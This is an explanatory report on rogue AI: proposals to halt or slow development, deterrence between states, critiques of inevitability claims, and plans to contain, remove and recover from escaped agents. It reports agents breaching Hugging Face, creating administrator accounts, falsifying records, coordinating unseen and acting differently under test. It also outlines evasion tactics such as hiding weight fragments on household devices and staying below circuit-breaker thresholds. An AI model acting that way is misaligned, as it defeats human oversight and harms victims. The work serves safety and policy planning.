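Many people who fear rogue AI deny that it is inevitable. Some want governments to halt the most dangerous projects, slow them down or deter rival states from attempting them, while others think better training can make rogue behaviour rare. Critics also say that the case for inevitability rests on weak assumptions, or that it suits the companies building the technology. Some AI has already acted without authority (claim 1), so these objections apply only to whether some AI will keep running with no owner (claim 2), whether some ownerless AI will do serious harm (claim 3) and whether humanity will lose control for good (claim 4).

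### Halting the most dangerous projects

The campaign group ControlAI and the computer scientist David Krueger want governments to stop companies from building AI that nobody can control. One argument that a halt is practical is that training a leading model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which few factories can make and few companies can afford. The data centres required are also hard to hide, so governments would only have to watch a small number of firms and sites.

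ControlAI wants the halt to come before training because it doesn't trust tests to catch a dangerous model in time. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) argues that testing an agent means running it on a computer, so an agent able to escape may do so during the test. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability or goal but cannot prove that a model has none, and models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. According to a talk by OpenAI staff that Bilge cites, many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in training, so a rule against releasing dangerous models would not have stopped them.

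According to Bilge, OpenAI's safety framework already says the company should stop development if it builds a model with "critical" hacking abilities, and in August 2026 OpenAI said it could no longer rule out such abilities in a forthcoming model. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Some politicians want a permanent ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI.

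A halt could succeed without preventing every rogue agent. Many capable models are freely available, as is the software that turns a chatbot into an agent, so people would keep building unreliable agents. Supporters of a halt can accept this and aim only to keep those agents too weak to threaten humanity. A lasting halt would then defeat claim 4, at least the version in which a superintelligent system escapes, and it would limit the harm in claim 3. It would defeat claim 2 only if existing models are too weak to support themselves, but Ball suspects in "On the Loose" that the best ones may already have the necessary abilities.

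The best reply is that governments would gradually lose the ability to enforce a halt. Suppose they banned any training run costing more than $1 billion, while better chips and methods cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. A model that cost $1 billion at the start would cost about $4 million five years later. To keep the same models out of reach, governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and would end up monitoring thousands of organisations instead of a few. A halt might slow the fall in costs, since companies would have less reason to look for better training methods, but it could not withdraw models people had already published.

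Every country with enough chips would also have to take part in a halt. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected even a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". Their refusals make a halt unlikely for now, but either government might change its mind after a serious incident.

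### Slowing down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a halt but wants AI companies to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement), and the attack on Hugging Face had persuaded him that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could cause a catastrophe. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to hack or deceive in any significant way and researchers would have learned little from the extra time. Now that models misbehave in ways researchers can study, he believes another year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

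Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. To stop China from overtaking the United States in the meantime, Amodei supports tighter controls on chip exports and stronger protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

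On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible American law. As Common Dreams summarises it, the law would include:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent safety tests, with government power to block unsafe models;
- outside evaluators working inside the companies;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successor;
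- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it makes its models more capable.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on its most advanced new models, except for safety work, and has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

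The length of the wait matters. A company that took 180 days to build each model would finish six in about three years. If it had to wait 14 days before starting work on each successor, it would finish five in that time, and with a 90-day wait it would finish four. The actual delay would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

Delay makes AI safer only if people use the time well. Suppose that each of the next ten generations of models has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 40%, whether the models arrive over five years or ten. If the extra years let researchers halve the risk from each generation, that chance falls to about 22%. Amodei's case therefore depends on safety research making good progress during the slowdown.

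David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, objected to both essays. In a September post, he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly on the most advanced AI and could slow down without anyone's permission. He added that they had commercial reasons to do so, because customers want predictable products and a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to huge legal claims. If they insisted on new regulation first, he would take it as a bid for "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes the post at length. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his response to the second essay, in which he said that large companies could absorb the fixed costs of complying, but that the rules would not work for the many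 small, customised models that businesses use.

Sacks is right that companies can slow down voluntarily. Anthropic did so with its delay, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a real disadvantage to its competitive position. But Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which limits how long one of them can wait for the rest. The duopoly isn't secure either. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four leading models between mid-October and 18 November, while OpenAI and Anthropic were talking about slowing down.

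Sacks's complaint about small models is harder to answer. Congress could protect small businesses by exempting these models, but some of them might be good enough to keep an ownerless agent running. As VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates have long worried about models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. A law narrow enough to satisfy Sacks would therefore do little about claim 2.

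Other critics disagree about whether Amodei's law would be too strong or too weak. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who would control it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports the measures but doubts that they would restrain a company determined to evade them, since it could write a risk report that technically complied with the law while revealing little. He adds that the companies are not giving outside evaluators quite the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

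OpenAI proposes limiting how far AI gets ahead of people, arguing that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold of ability. OpenAI would set the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. But better tools or more time to work can make an agent far more capable without changing its model's perplexity.

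A successful slowdown would make claim 4 less likely and give people more time to prepare for the harms in claim 3, but it could only postpone the outcome in claim 2. Amodei says that the right choices could make the risks very small but never zero.

There has been some movement towards international agreement. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. American companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. But 11 weeks after the first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

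### Sabotaging rival projects

If governments cannot agree to slow down, they might still deter one another from taking risks. Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed such a strategy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state on the verge of building superintelligent AI would threaten its rivals whether or not it could control the AI. It might use the AI to dominate them, and if it lost control, they would suffer along with everyone else. Rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, first by spying, then with covert cyberattacks on its training runs, and as a last resort by bombing its data centres. A government that expected this response would hold back. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after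 the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Deterrence doesn't require a treaty, but each state has to know roughly how advanced its rivals' AI is. During the Cold War, states could count each other's missile silos by satellite. A breakthrough in AI might come from a new training method, which wouldn't change how a data centre looks from outside. A government that misjudged its rival's progress could start a war over an ordinary commercial model, or attack too late. The attack would also have to do lasting damage, which is difficult if the developer keeps copies of the weights in several places.

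Sabotage could even create rogue AI. A government that wanted to attack covertly might well use autonomous hacking agents, and it could lose control of them.

Deterrence would weaken claim 4 if it worked, because it targets the few projects big enough to produce an AI that could overpower everyone. It would not stop a private individual from renting a server and releasing an agent, so it would not affect claim 2. For terrorists and other hostile groups, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang separately propose restricting access to advanced chips and secret weights. That has the same problem as a halt, since published models and cheaper computing give such groups other options.

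States might also hold back without being threatened if they came to doubt that winning was worth much. In a post that Exame reported in September, Ball asked whether he should envy another country for more quickly building machines that it could not control either.

### Making misbehaviour rarer

Amodei argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully companies train their models, how well they understand them and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. He criticises people who treat that chance as fixed and imagine AI development as a roll of "cosmic dice".

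The summer's incidents partly support him. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking the rules, and a developer that finds such a reward can remove it. OpenAI's later experiments also suggested that agents were far less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software its customers get. But developers can correct only the misbehaviour they notice and understand, and OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents were doing with their message board.

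A more basic problem is that careful developers can fix only their own models. Suppose one model does 90% of the world's AI work and cheats on 1% of its tasks, while a second model does the rest and cheats on 60%. Together they would cheat on 6.9% of tasks, and the second model would be responsible for almost nine-tenths of the cheating. If the first model's developer halved its cheating rate, the overall rate would fall only to about 6.5%. If the second model's developer cut its rate to 10%, the overall rate would fall to 1.9%.

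Amodei proposes a "race to the top", in which careful companies put pressure on the rest. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always take more interest in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it. thezvi likes this effect but considers even Anthropic's precautions woefully inadequate, and thinks the company also pushes its rivals to go faster by competing for the lead. The pressure also would not reach somebody who downloads a model and releases an agent on their own.

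The least careful developer matters even more for claim 2, because a single ownerless agent is enough to make it true. Some people also want to release such agents, and a model that never cheats might still run a business for nobody's benefit if its creator told it to. Better training could do much more to keep claims 3 and 4 from coming true. It would reduce the number of harmful agents, and if the most careful developers also had the most capable models, they could use those models against the rest.

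### Are the assumptions sound?

Some sceptics question whether the danger is plausible enough to justify any of these measures. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews the hidden assumptions behind academic arguments that AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. The three reviewers searched two large scholarly databases and found 233 entries. Removing duplicates and papers that did not focus on existential risk left 81 peer-reviewed papers, and at least two reviewers read each one.

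Bareis and colleagues found many bold claims with little evidence behind them, including models that assume accelerating growth and speculative calculations of when AI would pass a tipping point. Many papers described AI in human terms. Some defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or sentience, and one expected AI to develop motivations as it became aware of its "own mortality". Few considered the physical infrastructure that AI depends on, the power of large technology companies or how people and governments might respond. Bareis and colleagues hold that nobody can prove or disprove loss-of-control scenarios, only judge how plausible they are. They want researchers to pay more attention to the conditions that would have to be in place before control could be lost.

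The review is weaker evidence against the claims discussed here. Bareis and colleagues did their search in September 2024, almost two years before the attack on Hugging Face. They also excluded blogs and books, although they acknowledge that these dominate the debate, so they may have missed some of the best arguments and many of the worst. And claim 2 does not depend on consciousness, as Ball says explicitly.

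The criticism does apply to some of Ball's language, such as his comparison of the arrival of ownerless AI to the introduction of a new species into an ecosystem. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their paper for AI Snake Oil, object to treating AI like a separate species. The comparison can mislead because an invasive plant takes light and water directly from its surroundings, whereas an agent needs electricity, computers and a way to pay for them. People supply all of these, and some may refuse. The comparison takes for granted that an agent could get around their refusal, which is what has to be shown for claim 2 to hold.

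If Bareis and colleagues are right, much of the academic case for claim 4 loses its force, along with some of the case for claim 3. Both claims could still be true, but the criticism affects what governments should do. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a more ordinary technology, and a permanent halt would be a drastic measure.

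### Does "inevitable" excuse the builders?

Ball published "On the Loose" while working for a company that builds the kind of AI he was warning about. One reader objected that people in his position claim that "we can only stop endangering humanity if someone else makes us stop". Sacks similarly challenged Amodei and Altman, telling them that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it.

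Ball had expected readers to make a different accusation, that his warning was hype meant to shut down open-weight AI, win favourable regulation and raise the value of AI companies before they went public. He replied that if ownerless AI is inevitable, no ban on open models can prevent it. This reasonably answers the charge of seeking favourable regulation, but it does not address the reader's complaint. A company can benefit from talk of inevitability without asking for new rules, because people are less likely to blame it for something nobody could have prevented.

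The charge of self-interest against Ball, based on his employer, is a good reason to look closely at how he rules out prevention, but it doesn't refute his prediction or any of the four claims. He says there was probably no way to avoid ownerless AI "under even the best of circumstances", and certainly none given how little the world's governing classes understood about AI. Only the first statement supports the idea that the outcome was inevitable whatever anyone did, and Ball is less confident about it. The second describes a failure by governments, and better-informed governments might have done more.

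Someone can work for an AI company and still believe that rogue AI is preventable. Amodei, who runs one, insists that the size of the risk depends on what AI developers choose to do. OpenAI has said that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

Ball has also argued against fatalism. In the September post he wrote that human experts could no longer guarantee, or would soon be unable to guarantee, that the most advanced AI would not do dangerous and unpredictable things. He said it would be madness to race towards a world of unpredictable machines smarter than people. In his October lecture at Harvard he urged his audience to reject the "silent consensus" that humans will lose their primacy. According to The Harvard Crimson, he said that people in the industry accept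 it because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable". In *The Silent Consensus*, the version of the lecture that OpenAI published, he complains that the industry has plenty of hopeful visions of future technology but none of the institutions that would go with it.

These positions are compatible with "On the Loose" because they concern different claims. The essay predicts that some agents will have no owners and that some of those will do harm, which are claims 2 and 3. The lecture denies that humans must lose control of society, which is the slow route to claim 4. One agent without an owner is enough to make claim 2 true, but humans would lose control only if they gave it up across most of the economy. A law that 95% of companies obeyed might not prevent ownerless agents but could still keep humans in control of society. Ending the race is also consistent with the essay, since it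 could reduce the number of rogue agents even if it could not prevent them all.

Ball relies on competition to explain how humans might lose control. If a company with no human managers outperforms its rivals, the share of companies that ignore the law will soon grow beyond 5%. To prevent this, governments would have to keep such companies out of the market or remove their advantage in some other way. Ball gives little reason to expect success, since in "On the Loose" he doubts that the American government could even lead the creation of an identification system for AI agents.

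His remedies also seem to conflict. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile account of the lecture, reports that he favoured not building the most troublesome kinds of AI, restricting some information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. It says he preferred agreements and incentives to direct regulation, which he feared would drive development underground. "On the Loose" instead suggests that people might want more open-weight models for self-defence. Ball called that idea only "plausible", and the Salient may have overstated his support for secrecy. Even so, a government could not go far with either secrecy or open weights without giving up much of the other.

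## How could a rogue AI be stopped once it is loose?

If an agent escapes, somebody has to notice it, confirm what it is, cut it off from the things it depends on, remove every copy and repair the damage. Security teams follow much the same steps after an ordinary break-in. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adapts them to AI systems that nobody controls and concentrates on the later steps. Hugging Face and OpenAI went through the steps out of order in July 2026, when Hugging Face shut the agents out a week before anyone knew whose they were.

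### Noticing it and working out what it is

The victim may be the first to notice, as Hugging Face was in July. Some other incidents took much longer to come to light, and an executive at the security company Mitiga lists several in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

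In those cases, a developer at least had records to search. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, note that detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring. An ownerless agent running on published weights might have no developer watching it, in which case cloud companies, banks and victims would have to notice it instead. They lack a common international record of control failures and near misses. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes building one from short, structured reports.

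Investigators then have to find out whether a human is directing the agent. A government can arrest or threaten the people behind an attack, but not if the agent is acting on its own. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who was responsible, because this would shape the international response.

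AI can speed up an investigation, but it can also mislead investigators, as METR feared when it used an OpenAI model to study OpenAI's agents. US agencies now recommend having humans verify key facts and investigators cross-check them with a model from a different family, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

Officials also have to decide how sure they must be before they act. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Suppose that closing a group of data centres would cost $5 billion and, if the threat were real, would prevent $50 billion of damage. On average, closing them is worthwhile if the threat is more than 10% likely to be real. If the closure has only a 50% chance of working, the required probability rises to 20%. Waiting for better evidence would reduce the risk of a false alarm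 but give the agent time to spread.

### Cutting it off

Responders contain a rogue AI by targeting what it needs to survive. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, power supplies, factories and robots. Responders don't have to delete the AI at this stage, only stop it from operating freely.

The best method depends on what has gone wrong. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI deliberately works against the people trying to control it. Loss of control can also be accidental, without any AI resisting people. For example, AI systems might compete for electricity or money too quickly for people to intervene, or a society might depend on AI for so long that it forgets how to manage without it.

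For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic and easy to reset. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. A circuit breaker for AI would disconnect systems from one another while engineers looked for the fault. If the breaker itself failed, it should leave them disconnected. Circuit breakers suit a fast chain reaction much better than a gradual dependence on AI, because disconnection would itself harm a hospital that can no longer work without AI.

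A rogue AI could adapt by learning what sets off a circuit breaker and staying just below that level, so responders have to choose their measures as the situation develops. Gruetzemacher borrows the escalation ladder from nuclear strategy, in which more drastic steps need approval from more senior officials. Responders keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

The July attack mixed the two types. The agents coordinated through a message board that nobody had planned, which looks accidental, but they also created administrator accounts and falsified records. Gruetzemacher accepts that the types can overlap but does not explain how responders would tell them apart in time.

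He also sorts incidents into three classes, according to how much infrastructure responders would be justified in shutting down:

| Class | Measures against an adversary | Measures after an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of AI against the rogue | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a human must approve the next step |
| 1 | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying compute, coordinated international action | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks, emergency control of compute |
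| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, disconnection of infrastructure across borders |

Gruetzemacher's example for Class 0 is an agent in a data centre that spreads malware that exploits previously unknown flaws. Its operators detect and terminate the agent without closing anything beyond that data centre, although the malware may already have done great damage. Class 1 might apply to a swarm of self-copying agents spread across cloud services. Each would be fairly unsophisticated, but governments might have to close whole cloud regions to stop them. Class 2 is for an AI so capable and deeply embedded in infrastructure that humans are about to lose power to it. Cutting off electricity to stop it could deprive billions of people of medical care, food and water, so Gruetzemacher wants extremely strong evidence and approval at the highest political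 level first.

The threshold for using each class of measures should roughly match the harm those measures would do. Under this rule, an agent that did nothing more than earn money to cover its running costs would never justify Class 1 measures, even if nobody could find its owner.

A developer or cloud company can usually handle Class 0 alone. But ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can reach many connected services. Responders would also have to cancel the agent's passwords and other credentials on every service that accepts them. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports another concern from the workshop, that an agent's failures may unfold faster than people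 can react.

Class 1 needs governments, cloud companies and network operators to act together, often in several countries. If the swarm has moved onto home computers, they may be unable to switch it off even together.

### Removing every copy before reopening

Containment makes it easier to remove copies faster than new ones appear, but only while the measures are in force. Suppose a swarm of 1,000 agents grows by 10% a day if unrestrained. Responders shut down the networks it uses, remove 99% of the copies and then reconnect everything. The ten survivors would be back to 1,000 in about seven weeks, and society would have endured the shutdown and gained only that delay.

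A rogue AI might hide some copies of itself. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that splits its weights among thousands of household devices and leaves behind a small program that follows the news. When the news suggests the emergency is ending, the program puts the AI back together. Running a model across so many devices would be very slow, as he admits, but the AI might by then know why its first attempt failed.

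The owners of the affected machines would have to do much of the removal. They can erase disks, rebuild systems from clean copies and replace hardware they don't trust. Nobody can currently confirm that every owner has done so. If the AI runs on an open-weight model, removing every copy of the weights is hopeless. The realistic aim is then to find the running agents and take away their stored memories, credentials and money, so that anyone trying to revive them would have to start again.

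If governments cannot find every copy of the AI, they could leave part of the containment in place indefinitely. Gruetzemacher thinks they would be strongly tempted to reconnect, especially if the AI stayed quiet.

Recovery begins with checking that the same failure cannot happen again. The US agencies recommend rebuilding from versions known to be sound, testing every shutdown mechanism before a restart, and replaying the incident to confirm that the new controls would have caught it. OpenAI's restart on 7 July would have failed a check for recurrence, since its agents had a new message board running by the end of the next day.

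After a Class 1 or Class 2 shutdown, governments would also have to restore payments, deliveries and public services. Gruetzemacher expects even a few days without digital infrastructure to cause severe supply problems. The Department of Homeland Security is responsible for preparing the United States for such disruption, but the public does not know whether its plans would work on a national scale.

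### RAND's three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), also written for RAND, examines three responses to an AI that has spread around the world and threatens human survival. All three might work globally, and the United States might be able to carry them out alone at short notice.

Defenders could use **another AI** against the rogue. A "hunter/killer" AI would break into the machines the rogue was using and delete it. A cruder version, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself everywhere and use up the computing power the rogue needed. The defenders would have one large advantage, because they could give their AI whole data centres while the rogue would have to steal what it used.

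However, the hunter would have to beat an AI that obeyed no restrictions while still obeying its own restrictions. Vermeer suspects that this may be impossible. Hugging Face did use AI to detect and analyse the July intrusion, but it was working on its own systems, which is far easier than chasing an opponent through other people's. This option would do the least damage to infrastructure. The main risk is a second rogue AI, or vermin that keep clogging the world's computers after the first rogue AI is gone.

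**An internet shutdown.** This would stop the AI from copying itself to new machines or coordinating the copies it had. Vermeer considers three methods:

- The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that carry traffic between networks. Nearly the whole internet would become unreachable, but many of these companies are outside the United States, and almost all of them would have to act at once.
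- The operators of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, could shut down its 13 root servers. Nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, as stored copies of the directory expired, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- Workers could disconnect the buildings where networks meet and the landing points of undersea cables. Closing the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important cables would disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchanges and hundreds of cables, as well as satellites and private links.

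Shutting down the internet would interrupt banking, public safety, traffic control and many industrial systems. Existing copies of the AI would remain, and people would have to coordinate removing them without the internet.

One option is to explode a nuclear weapon high above the Earth, producing an electromagnetic pulse that sends a surge of voltage through electronics on the ground. The pulse's electric field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long. A windowless building with metal walls would cut this to about 50 volts, and large data centres may well have similar protection. Vermeer concludes that the only way to know how much equipment a pulse would destroy is to set one off.

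Each explosion would produce a field close to full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land about 150. The pulses would cripple the electricity supply, and other nuclear powers could easily mistake them for the start of a war. If the AI survived on shielded machines, people would have destroyed the communications and power they needed to fight it.

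Vermeer considers the AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative. He suggests that governments might send in a hunter AI first and then restrict the internet. Gruetzemacher would save the hunter for the removal stage, because a hunter cannot immediately cut a rogue AI off from its power or compute. Sending the hunter first gives the rogue AI more time to spread, but if it is sent later, it may be unable to travel through the networks that responders have shut down.

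In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*, Vermeer says of this extreme case, "We have only bad options left to us." The article adds that all three options assume humans still control their governments and armed forces. They are therefore relevant to claim 4, that humanity will lose control for good, but only while the loss is incomplete. They would be far too destructive to use against most of the agents that could make claims 2 and 3 true. Vermeer thinks an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction is unlikely, but he wants governments to plan with their allies before any crisis begins.

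### The Conficker precedent

People have already had to contain software that its authors no longer controlled. Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another), appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows machines. Every day it generated a list of 250 domain names, which infected machines contacted for instructions. The worm's authors could send new commands by registering just one of these names.

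Researchers worked out how the worm generated its domain names and began registering them first. In February 2009, Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that manage domain names formed what became the Conficker Working Group. The worm's authors responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day, of which each machine tried 500. If the group missed a single name, the worm's authors could reach about 1% of those machines that day. The group persuaded domain registries in more than 100 countries to help block the names, but the worm's authors got at least one update through by having infected machines pass it directly to one another.

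The worm's creators eventually abandoned it, but it kept running. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected six years after the group took over the domains. The group had largely contained the worm, but removing it depended on millions of owners who often didn't know their computers were infected.

The response to Conficker is an encouraging precedent for cooperation, since competing companies and registries around the world acted together without waiting for a treaty. But the worm relied on its creators for new instructions, so blocking their messages left it nearly harmless. A self-sovereign agent makes its own decisions, so cutting it off from its creator would not stop it. The companies and registries also had about three months to organize before they announced their group, whereas OpenAI's agents were running commands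 on Hugging Face's servers roughly a day after they found the first passwords.

In another respect, an AI agent is easier to contain than the Conficker worm, which could sit unnoticed on an old office computer without costing anyone money. Responders can look for an agent's unusual computing bills and freeze the accounts that pay them.

### Who could give the orders?

The Conficker group relied on volunteers, but shutting down a cloud region would need legal authority. Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree in advance on what counts as a loss of control. Under their proposal, developers would set rules for raising the alarm and practise them in regular exercises. Governments would consider compulsory reporting, protect employees who came forward, and coordinate with other countries.

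Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) add a scale for rating how serious an event is in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. A "deviation" causes some harm, but less economic damage than the threshold US agencies use to identify a national-level event. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, while a "strict" one ends in human extinction. Officials could use this scale to judge whether they faced a national emergency, then use Gruetzemacher's classes to decide how much to shut down. Stix and colleagues also call for emergency plans that are easy to carry out, and warn that a vague definition of loss of control would encourage false alarms.

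China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Chatham House, a British policy institute, suggests that existing bodies prepare procedures for incidents that cross borders. The Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and the UN's technology office could write protocols for other emergencies, both without waiting for a new treaty.

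In June 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline, and Mythos 5 later returned in a limited form with added safeguards, according to Axios. Anthropic could comply because it ran the models itself, but if an agent had no owner, there would be no one to carry out such an order.

### What the rules require

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for handling "control incidents", in which one or more AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach their operator's limits. The July attack would clearly qualify. The agencies exclude cases where a hacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, because they treat the agent's actions as instructed.

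The practices are voluntary. Companies should first make any legally required reports, and may then share further details with NIST and the National Security Agency. National Law Review predicts that courts and insurers will use the practices as a benchmark anyway. The Mitiga executive complained in TechRadar that the agencies wrote them for organisations that train or test agents and largely neglected the outsiders whose systems those agents attack. His company sells security services, but the point is fair, since Hugging Face was one of those outsiders. The definition also fits self-sovereign agents poorly, because it assumes an operator who sets limits.

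State laws go further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A swarm growing by 10% a day would be a third larger after 72 hours and more than four times larger after 15 days.

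California's law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so that category would exclude the attack on Hugging Face. A separate category, for models that deceive their developers to get around controls, might cover some similar cases. Reporting deadlines also have no effect until the developer discovers the incident. In July, OpenAI didn't discover the attack until a week after it had ended.

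Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill would require major developers to keep the ability to restrict, slow down or shut down their own models, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA, could order them to use it if an AI sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hid its actions from monitors or pursued a goal its developer never intended. Unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage could also justify an order. The response would have to be proportionate, so officials might begin by having a company disable one of the model's abilities or reduce its computing power.

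Under the "AI Kill Switch Act", the company would carry out a shutdown order itself, and the government would have no direct means of shutting down the model. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that such a law was very unlikely to let the government solve a cyber intrusion immediately. He also feared that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. The second objection is speculative, but the first has some force because officials cannot order a shutdown until somebody has noticed the problem and identified the model.

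The bill also has gaps. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and to companies that sell access to such a system and earn at least $500 million a year from it. As described, it might not cover an unreleased research prototype like the main model in the July attack. It also wouldn't help much against a copy that had escaped to rented or stolen machines, because the developer could fully comply with the order by shutting down every server it owned while the copy kept running elsewhere.

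## What would make a society harder for a rogue AI to harm?

Ordering a developer to shut down its AI cannot stop a copy that is running on someone else's machines. How much damage the copy does will depend partly on whether the owners of its targets have patched their software, whether engineers can still run the power grid by hand, and how much food and medicine people have stored. People have to make preparations like these before any incident. The preparations do little to stop an agent from keeping itself running without an owner (claim 2), but they can reduce the harm it does (claim 3) and make it less likely that humanity loses control for good (claim 4).

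### Keeping control recoverable

Gruetzemacher describes two kinds of resilience. The first aims to ensure that people can always regain control, however capable the AI. A response plan is useless once control is impossible to regain. He therefore wants governments to identify in advance every way people could permanently lose control and change the conditions that would allow it, so that the worst remaining cases are extremely damaging but still recoverable.

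In his first example, robots would stop working unless they regularly received a coded authorisation from equipment under human control, and their hardware would enforce this so that no software could override it. In his second, large power systems would keep a physical shutdown control that hackers could not bypass, and restarting them would require two people to prove their identities on site.

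These measures can work without anyone outwitting the AI. If the authorisation depends on a secret 256-bit key, a computer that tried a billion billion of the about 10^77 possible keys every second would need more than 10^51 years on average to find the right one. An AI would do better to look for a flaw in the cryptography, steal the key or talk somebody into handing it over. Gruetzemacher wants to leave a rogue AI with only uncertain methods such as persuasion, which may fail or expose the AI. But he assumes in his examples that systems now considered secure would hold against a superintelligent AI, which nobody can test yet.

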